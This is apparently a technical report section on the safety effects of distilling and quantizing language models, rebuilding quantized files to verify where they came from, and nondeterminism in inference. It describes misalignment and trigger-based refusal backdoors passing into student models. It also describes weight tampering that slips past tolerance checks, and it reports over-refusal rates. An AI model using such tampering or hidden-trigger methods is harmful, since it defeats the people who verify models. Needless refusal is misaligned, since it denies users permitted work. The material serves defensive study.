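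## What a distilled model inherits from its teacher

For safety purposes, a distilled student is a new model because its weights are different from the teacher's, whereas a 4-bit build is still made from the original's weights, even after a safety repair. If the student's network is also smaller, nobody can mirror or scale its differences from the teacher the way Kaya did with rounding errors.

A distilled model can also keep behaviour from before distillation, because most developers start from a small model that has already had some training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with the same models before distillation. The token probabilities before and after distillation were closer on unsafe replies than on safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe replies came from the student's starting model and not from the teacher.

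### Learning from probabilities or from text

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, give the standard loss for distillation on a teacher's probabilities:

L = (1 − α) · [−log p_S(y)] + α · KL(p_T ‖ p_S).

Here y is the correct next token, p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and α sets how much weight the teacher's probabilities get. Before computing the probabilities in the KL term, the developer can divide both models' scores by a temperature above 1 to make them more even.

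Suppose the teacher begins its reply with a refusal 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, while the student does so 60% and 40% of the time. If the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, the KL term is 0.23, and training pulls the student towards 90% and 10%. If the student learns from sampled text instead, the loss is −log p_S(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote. Over very many samples, this pulls the student towards the same probabilities. But a reply with a probability of one in 100,000 will rarely appear in the sampled text, whereas the teacher's probabilities always include it. With greedy decoding, even the 10% option would never appear, because the teacher always writes its most likely token.

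In a third variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it. Developers can't always choose between these methods, because some commercial teacher models output only text.

Distilled models, called students, may not closely resemble their teachers. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained over 4,000 mostly small image, audio and text networks, and found that many students were only slightly more like the teacher than networks trained without it. Where the resemblance was clear, distillation had increased the student's agreement with the teacher more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. Some of this difference is expected, because any good network already agrees with most of the teacher's correct answers.

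### Harmless training that weakened refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions and α = 0.5. They varied the prompt template between a chat format, which marks where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end, and a plain format without these markers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two test sets, with all requests in the chat format. The last column is for students trained on the dataset's own answers, with no teacher.

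| Student | Test set | Before | Distilled, plain | Distilled, chat | No teacher, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

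The chat format did more damage in all six rows, but the teacher's part in this is doubtful. In three of the rows, students trained without a teacher did slightly worse than the distilled ones, so much of the loss probably comes from any further training on harmless chat data.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. But in the Llama and Gemma pairs, no score rose by more than 2.3 points when only the student or only the teacher was given the chat format. The combination of student and teacher formats seems to matter, though it doesn't explain why Llama's HarmBench score more than doubled when neither model was given the chat format.

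Distillation in the chat format also changed the models internally in a way that quantization had not. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal direction's cosine similarity was above 0.97 in every quantized build, but between 0.53 and 0.75 after chat-format distillation. It stayed at 0.97 in the plain-format Llama student, however, so this measurement would not have revealed that student's HarmBench losses.

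Training a student model on its teacher's refusals doesn't reliably make it safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. On a separate set of 3,150 prompts, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. The training raised the success rate from 5.0% to 21.6% against Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% against Qwen3-8B, with no significant change for Llama-3-8B. A judge classed a third of o1-mini's replies as careful discussions of sensitive topics rather than plain refusals. Removing these replies from the training data reduced the damage and made two of the students safer than before.

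The student in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was much worse than its teacher, but a distillation method designed to transfer safe behaviour can produce students that are better than their teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher had been steered so strongly towards refusing that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned to refuse harmful requests without picking up the over-refusal.

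### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The students can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, they first trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They had this teacher solve school maths problems, removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Some of these answers recommended murder. Students trained on number sequences from the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

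They also proved that it should happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simple case, suppose the teacher's training changed those weights by a small amount Δ, and let the matrix J describe how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this and the teacher's own change is

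Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, whatever the training text is about.

A smaller student can't start from its teacher's weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find some transfer of animal preferences through number sequences in small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. Between Pythia models of different sizes, 18% did so, with a median increase of 1.9 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between OLMo and Qwen chat models and found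 no transfer. Number sequences evidently transfer preferences only weakly between unlike models.

### Harm avoidance learned from correct answers

Worked answers to ordinary questions pass on more of the teacher's behaviour. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to train one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another copy to avoid it. Both copies and the unmodified model then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained students from three other model families on the correct answers.

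The result was measured with ManagerBench, which makes a model choose between its operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the harm.

| Model | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teachers themselves | – | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
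| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students' scores ranked in the same order as their teachers' scores but did not match them. Ministral's best result was 22 points below its teacher's, while Qwen2.5 scored slightly higher than the same teacher. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and all three Granite students scored between 30% and 31%.

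Refusal tests did not detect the difference between the teachers, which complied with 4.5% to 5.5% of HarmBench requests. These tests could also have led a developer to pick the wrong student. After Tang and Yen gave two of the Qwen2.5 students further safety training, the harm-accepting teacher's student complied with fewer HarmBench requests than the unmodified teacher's student (4.0% versus 7.0%), but it also avoided harm in fewer of the ManagerBench cases (39.3% versus 52.1%).

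The tendency was also hard to filter out. At about 2% of token positions, the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the gap between their students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. The gap also remained when another model rewrote the answers, and when the students were trained by on-policy distillation, which used no text from the teachers.

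### Behaviour that appears only with a trigger

A teacher may behave normally except when a certain word or phrase appears in the prompt. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then used the same 3,000 ordinary questions to train some students on the teacher's text and others on its probabilities. None of the students' training examples showed the triggered refusal. The table gives the percentage of triggered requests that students refused when the trigger consisted of the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

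| Student | Teacher | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 100.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

A student can learn little about a triggered behaviour from text that never includes it, but the teacher's probabilities still contain traces of it. The individual trigger words also occur in ordinary questions, which probably helped the students learn the behaviour. When the triggers were arbitrary, such as "19152", students trained on the probabilities refused between 6.5% and 46% of triggered requests. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

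Mansurov and colleagues contrast this with a broader trait, knowledge of a benchmark, which did pass through text. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, after learning from number sequences written by a teacher trained on that benchmark, compared with 47.4% after learning from an ordinary teacher's numbers. The evidence from their other benchmark, GPQA, is much weaker because the difference there is only about three questions. The smaller Gemma student's score on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, though it had room to rise.

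The scoring method also affected the measured refusal rates here. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, while the students had learned to refuse in different words. Searching for the fixed sentence therefore gave 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests.

### How much of a weakened refusal reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by pushing their activations against the refusal direction at several strengths. Each teacher answered harmless prompts, and an unmodified copy of the same model learned from the answers. The transfer ratio is

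τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate),

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded, and the control student learned from the normal teacher. A ratio of 1 would mean that all of the weakening had passed on.

| Strength of push | Llama-2-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama τ | Qwen τ |
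|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | -0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A Llama teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, and its student complied with 5%, which is too close to the control's 2% to distinguish with 100 prompts. The ratio between the student's and teacher's rates varies too much across models and strengths to calculate a student's failure rate from its teacher's.

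The experiment has no control in which the teacher gets a random push of the same size, so some of the damage might come from disturbing the teacher at all. Each student was also the same size as its teacher and started from the same weights, so these figures may not apply to a smaller student from another family.

### Training routes for reasoning models

Distillation is also a common way to make small reasoning models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares it with supervised training on written reasoning and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table gives averages over several models for each method. In the last row, the models judged whether everyday actions were wrong, a task they had no reason to refuse.

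| Behaviour, neutral system prompt | Ordinary chat models | Supervised | Reinforcement | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped replies | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Needless refusals | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

The distilled models protected private data better than the chat models did. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal such data, the distilled models leaked it in 5.1% of cases, against 22.4% for the chat models. When the examples encouraged leaking, the distilled models leaked it in 49.7% of cases, against 96.5%. The distilled models may simply refuse more readily, which would explain both this gain and the needless refusals. But they weren't more cautious in general, since they declined only 8.2% of questions about events after their training data ended, against 24.5% for the chat models.

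The three routes are less separate than they appear in the table. Kini and colleagues compare DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model with a chat model, but the distilled model was built on a maths model. DeepScaleR, one of the reinforcement-learning models, is that same distilled model with further training. The figures are therefore stronger evidence of a difference between finished reasoning models and chat models than of any particular change caused by distillation itself.

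### Testing the student as a new model

Testers expect a quantized build to behave almost like the original, so a paired test with a small margin is a sensible check. They have no such expectation of a distilled student. They can give the student and its teacher the same prompts, but the pass mark has to limit the student's own failures rather than how much it differs from the teacher. Comparing the student with its starting model also shows what the distillation changed.

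The teacher's results are still a good guide to what to test first. The student's tests need extra prompts for any known weakness of the teacher or the starting model, such as a bias, poor results in some language or vulnerability to a certain jailbreak. But testers can't assume the student will pass wherever the teacher did. Gemma-2-2B ended up with a jailbreak rate of 21.6% after learning from a teacher with a rate of 3.1%. Nor can testers assume the student will fail wherever the teacher did, since the Llama student's rate stayed at 5%.

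The tests also have to cover traits the teacher wasn't known to have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers that favoured one colour sometimes raised a student's preference for a different colour more than for the teacher's favourite. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that two teachers with about the same measured preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents. Whatever its legal status, a student therefore needs the same full evaluation as any new model. That includes refusals, over-refusal, bias, privacy and decisions as an agent, in every language it will serve.

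Even a full evaluation is unlikely to find behaviour that depends on an unknown trigger. Cloud and colleagues recommend examining where models and training data come from. For a student, this means recording its teacher, starting model and training data, and whether it learned from text or probabilities. A teacher of unknown origin is a bigger risk if the student learns from its probabilities. Once the student has passed its own evaluation, paired tests against it are enough for any 4-bit build made from it.

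## Rebuilding a quantized file to show where it came from

A paired test can't show that a third party's 4-bit file came from the original. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider can confirm the file's origin by re-derivation, which means repeating the quantization and checking that the result matches bit for bit.

Re-derivation would also make safety tests more useful. If a developer's own 4-bit build matched the download exactly, the developer's refusal tests on that build would apply to the download too, as long as both ran with the same settings.

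### What a signature covers

Developers can already sign their models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A program hashes every file in the release, including the weights and the tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes with the developer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security.

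A 4-bit file contains different bytes from the original, so it has a different hash and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. CoSAI wants a new signature for every quantized or distilled version. But that signature only shows who made the file, and someone who had tampered with the weights could also validly sign the result. The signer can add a statement of what went into the file, but readers have to trust that statement unless they can repeat the process.

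Developers can avoid the third party by making the quantized files themselves. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, contains the automated process that converts the company's Granite models. Users then have to trust only IBM, though a signature from IBM wouldn't show that the conversion was done correctly.

### The inputs that determine the file

Liu and Tsai identify five inputs that a GGUF file depends on:

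- **Weights:** the full-precision file that someone fed to the quantization program.
- **Recipe:** the number format of each tensor, which is a table of weights such as one layer's matrix. A name like Q4_K_M stands for a mix of formats.
- **Calibration data:** llama.cpp condenses sample text into an *importance matrix*, which tells it which rounding errors matter most. Some files use none.
- **Build environment:** the version of llama.cpp, the type of processor, and the compiler and settings that turned the source code into a program.
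- **Tokenizer and metadata:** these include the chat template with its turn markers.

The last item can matter as much as the weights. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested two files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that had no chat template. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 coding tasks. With the right template, the same files solved 98 and 101.

### What 198 publishers' pages leave out

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Two contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they read the header of one file and the model card, which describes the model. None had enough information recorded there to rebuild the quantized file.

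The weights and calibration data were often available. Liu and Tsai could obtain them for 148 repositories, or 111 if the repository itself had to include a full-precision file. No model card fully described the build environment. Only 19 named the version of llama.cpp, and none named the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that turned out to matter.

The zero partly results from the scoring rule. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. For 44 of the 198 files, Liu and Tsai hadn't shown that the environment makes any difference. A verifier can also try likely environments until one gives a match, which worked for at least three files. The census therefore measures how well publishers keep records. Nobody has measured how many of the files a determined outsider could rebuild.

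### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, bartowski, who keeps unusually good records and provides the full-precision weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp version. The table shows how many tensors matched exactly. "Card only" means Liu and Tsai used the published inputs and llama.cpp's standard recipe. x86 processors are common in PCs and servers, and Apple's current computers use arm64.

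| File | Tensors | x86, card only | x86, with recipe | arm64, with recipe | arm64, with recipe and contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
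| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

Only one of the eight files matched when rebuilt from the model card alone. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had departed from the standard Q4_K_M recipe in 75 to 100 tensors, such as by keeping some at 32 bits. Liu and Tsai therefore read the actual formats from the header of the finished file. Using the header doesn't make the test circular, because the rebuild still has to produce every rounded weight from the full-precision file. With these formats, seven of the eight files matched on x86.

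Rebuilding the files on arm64 also required turning off a compiler setting called floating-point contraction, which was already off in the default x86 build. Five files then matched the published ones completely. Two others differed in only one tensor, in which some blocks contain only zeros. The two processor types store different codes for these blocks, but both codes restore to zero, so the rebuilt models are numerically the same as the published ones.

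Liu and Tsai never reproduced the published 7B Q4_K_M file. It was made with an older version of llama.cpp that tailors the quantization code to the processor of the machine that compiles it, and none of the six configurations they tried was the right one. Four honest rebuilds of a related 1.5B model from the same release produced three different files, none identical to the published one.

There is some evidence from a second publisher, Ollama. Patodiya rebuilt five low-bit files from its official library, and all five matched tensor for tensor, though one matched only after Patodiya changed the format of 32 tensors. These files used no importance matrix, so Patodiya had one fewer input to get right.

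The importance matrix is hard to replace when it's missing. Liu and Tsai recomputed the one for Qwen3.5-0.8B from the sample text linked in its model card. None of the 186 entries matched the original exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. Using the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the matrix itself, not just the sample text.

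The rebuilds started from bartowski's full-precision files, which are themselves conversions of the developers' releases. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion only for the 1.5B model, and their result matched bartowski's file exactly. For the other models, a match shows that the 4-bit file came from bartowski's full-precision file, but not that the full-precision file contains the developer's model.

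### How a compiler setting changes a weight

Quantization in llama.cpp is deterministic on any one machine. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, build and format ten times each, and each combination produced the same file every time. Differences arise between builds, when the program chooses a scale for each block of weights.

The K types search for the scale with the smallest squared error instead of fitting the largest weight. For the earlier weights of 0.70, -0.33, 0.12 and 0.02, a scale of 0.1 restores the largest one exactly and gives a total squared error of 0.00170. Scales of 0.102 and 0.1017 both give 0.00150 to five decimal places. When two scales are this close, a tiny difference in the arithmetic can decide which one the program keeps.

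Contraction creates such differences by merging a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a processor keeps only two significant digits, the total error so far is 0.03, and the program needs to add 1.2 × 1.2 to it.

- **Separate steps:** 1.44 rounds to 1.4. Adding 0.03 gives 1.43, which rounds to 1.4.
- **Contracted:** 1.44 + 0.03 is 1.47, which rounds to 1.5.

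If the best scale so far has an error of 1.5, the new scale beats it in the first case and only ties in the second. Real processors keep far more digits, so the rounding difference matters only when two scales nearly tie, but a model has millions of blocks where that can happen. In a Q4_K_M build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, contraction changed 0.22% of the weights, usually by very little. The Q8_0 build has no scale search and came out the same on both processors.

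Turning contraction off barely affects quality. It raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is within the measurement error. Liu and Tsai measured this for only one model and format, and didn't test refusals. The rounding errors that shifted refusals in Kaya's tests affected nearly every weight, so contraction seems unlikely to shift them noticeably. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp's quantization code was still open in September 2026.

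### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who can't reproduce the exact environment might accept small differences and attribute them to the compiler. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering such a verifier could miss. Changing a 4-bit code by one step typically moves a weight about 20 times as far as contraction does, so simple statistics can detect many random edits. But a verifier who must allow for several possible environments could miss changes to almost 0.2% of the weights, or about 2 million edits in the 1.5B model.

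Targeted edits are worse. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the change. The same approach failed on another of their three test sentences, but one success is enough to rule out a tolerance as a security check. Exact re-derivation produces a mismatch for any edit.

Rebuilding only a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If someone has altered m of a file's N blocks and the verifier rebuilds k of them, the chance of catching at least one altered block is

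1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. A 7B model has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them have been altered, rebuilding about 810,000 is enough for a 95% chance of detection. If only one has been altered, the verifier needs to rebuild 95% of the file. Checking the original's hash also means downloading all 14 GB of it, so the verifier might as well rebuild everything.

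### A signed manifest and a public log

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest listing all five inputs, including the hashes of the original weights and the importance matrix. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and post signed reports of a match or mismatch to a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Users could look up a file there without rebuilding it. If the recorded inputs can produce only one output, a single honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim.

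Parts of this already exist. The tool ggufpacker packages the inputs and checks that different machines produce the same file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a public log of model signatures, which lets a company notice if an insider signs a model in its name. That log records who signed each model, and the proposed one would also record whether anyone managed to rebuild the file.

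The proposal is based on Debian, a version of Linux whose users mostly install ready-made programs. Each official build produces a .buildinfo file that records the build environment. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, dates this format to 2014. A public service uses these files to try to rebuild the packages bit for bit. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports a success rate of over 98% for the next release. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would keep new packages out of its testing version if the service could not reproduce them, but allowed for exceptions in a follow-up message.

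Debian's task was easier in one respect, because many of the differences between its builds came from timestamps and file paths, which developers can standardise without changing what a program does. With quantization, the differences are in the weights, so publishers have to either use a setting that gives the same weights everywhere or record the environment precisely enough for others to recreate it.

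### Exact copies that do not work

A file can match its rebuild, which shows that the conversion was faithful, and still be useless. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's library and found seven that solved at most 6 of 164 coding tasks. Five of the seven were the files that matched their rebuilds tensor for tensor. At Q2_K, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved no tasks, and neither did its exact rebuild. When Patodiya added an importance matrix and changed nothing else, the model solved between 106 and 113.

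The rebuilds did help to find the cause. An earlier version of Patodiya's study compared the Qwen and Phi files with another publisher's calibrated files and blamed faulty conversion. The rebuilds matched the Qwen and Phi files exactly, which showed that the conversion was sound and that the problem came from quantizing without calibration.

A quantized file that lost refusals through ordinary rounding would still match its rebuild, so it still needs a paired refusal test. A rebuild can confirm which recipe and importance matrix the publisher chose, but not that they were good choices. Someone could also craft an original model that turns harmful only when quantized, and an exact rebuild would reproduce the harmful version.

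Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantization, which runs on CPUs. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ usually run on GPUs, where exact rebuilds may be harder. *Sable* (2026) describes an 8-bit method whose developers publish the program, its random seed and its calibration data. Two runs gave identical models, but a rebuild on other hardware can occasionally differ when there is a tie. Where exact rebuilding fails, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation, in which a protected part of the processor signs a record of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware, because they couldn't repeat the work to check the result.

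## Why the same model gives different outputs on different processors

Even a model file that matches its rebuild bit for bit can give different replies to the same prompt on two machines, or on one machine at different times. This happens because the order in which processors add numbers can vary. That variation can also change a quantized file when someone builds it on another processor.

Suppose two processors each keep three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 1.00 and five terms of 0.004. The first processor adds the small terms to 1.00 one at a time. Each addition gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, so the total is 1.00. The second processor adds the small terms together first, gets 0.020, and ends with 1.02. If another token scores 1.01, greedy decoding picks it on the first processor but not on the second. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the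 rest of the two replies may have little in common.

Real formats are only a little finer than this. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. GPUs reduce the rounding error by keeping running totals in 32 bits inside most operations, but they generally round the results to 16 bits before the next operation.

### Batch size

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports the result that prompted most of the later work. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City".

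Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch depends on traffic. The kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, divide their work differently for different batch sizes, so a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. For example, one core might add up all 100 terms of a sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel might give five cores 20 terms each and then add the five results. A common alternative explanation is that a GPU does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish, but when the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results matched exactly.

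The effect also occurs with long prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of SGLang, an open-source serving program. In 50 trials with randomly composed batches, Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different outputs for prompts that shared a 2,048-token opening.

### Kernels and the number of GPUs

Software often chooses a kernel's settings by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single A100 changed the choice for one of the nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Some settings determine how the kernel splits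 its sums, so even restarting a server could change its outputs if the server repeats the search.

Tensor parallelism can also split sums across GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that it divides some matrices so that each GPU computes separate outputs, which doesn't change how any output is summed. It divides other matrices so that each GPU computes part of every output, and the grouping of the additions then depends on the number of GPUs. For example, one GPU might add eight terms from first to last, while two GPUs would each add four and then combine the totals. Pipeline parallelism doesn't have this problem because it keeps each layer's sums on one GPU.

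*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the combined effect under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point.

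The text varied far more, with replies to over 90% of the 500 problems diverging at some point. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of the model's reply length for a problem averaged about 9,200 tokens, compared with 211 or less for two ordinary chat models, which don't write a long chain of thought.

### GPU generations and near ties

Different generations of GPU also do arithmetic differently. Nvidia's tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix multiplication, round intermediate results in undocumented ways that changed between generations. When Cooper and colleagues ran three models on the three GPUs with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, at least two of the GPUs gave different replies to between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. On average, the replies first differed after 65 to 208 tokens.

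The same study also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic: Llama-3.2's chat template puts the current date in the system prompt. In runs that spanned two calendar days, the date change alone made as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to diverge between GPUs. A tester who wants repeatable results therefore has to keep the date constant too.

Cooper and colleagues' data explain why small errors matter so often. A token changes only if the error is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. Let g be this gap and Δ the amount by which a different GPU shifts it. Only shifts in one direction can change the winner, so the chance of a change at any one token is about

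p = ½ · E[P(g < |Δ|)],

where E is the average over shifts, and the chance that a reply of L tokens diverges is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

The models' most likely token usually led the second by a wide margin. The median gap was 4 to 19, on a scale where a gap of 0.7 makes one token twice as likely as the other. But about 1% of gaps were below 0.1, and the share below smaller thresholds falls roughly in proportion. With 16-bit arithmetic, the median shift was 0.063, which gives about a 0.3% chance of a different choice at each token. About 60% of 300-token replies would then diverge. Higher precision makes divergence rarer but doesn't rule it out. With 32-bit arithmetic, the median shift was about 0.00002, and only about 0.03% of such replies would diverge.

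Most of these changes probably don't affect whether a model refuses. In a clear refusal, the first token scores well above the alternatives, and a change to a later token may only alter the wording. Changing the hardware also altered few scores in Kübler and colleagues' tests. But the experiments on batch size and GPUs used maths, science, coding and general questions, so they don't show how often a model switches to complying with a harmful request it would otherwise narrowly refuse.

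### CPUs and expert routing

Moving from a GPU to a CPU changes the kernels, the number of cores and the arithmetic units, so there is no reason to expect identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab notes that services running on CPUs have the same batch-size problem as those on GPUs. Some CPU kernels also process part of a list with instructions that handle several numbers at once and the rest with ordinary instructions, and the two kinds of instruction sometimes round differently.

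A CPU can reproduce a GPU's results if its software imitates the GPU's arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, which does this for three generations of tensor cores but is about ten times slower. That speed may be acceptable for checking a disputed reply, but probably not for running a full safety test.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny error into a large one. Suppose a router sends each token to the two experts with the highest scores, and the second and third experts score 0.201 and 0.200. An error of 0.002 can make the router choose the third expert instead of the second, and their outputs may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes numerical mismatches much more severe in such models, but they don't measure the effect. Routing doesn't add randomness of its own, though. The Qwen3 model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture-of-experts model, and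 all 1,000 of its replies were identical once Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of additions.

### Reusing earlier computations

Chat services and agents resend the whole conversation with every request. To avoid recomputing it, most servers keep the KV cache from the previous request and process only the new text, which is called prefix caching. The kernels then handle a few new tokens at a time instead of the full prompt, which can change the order of additions. This can alter the reply, even though reusing the stored keys and values should make no difference.

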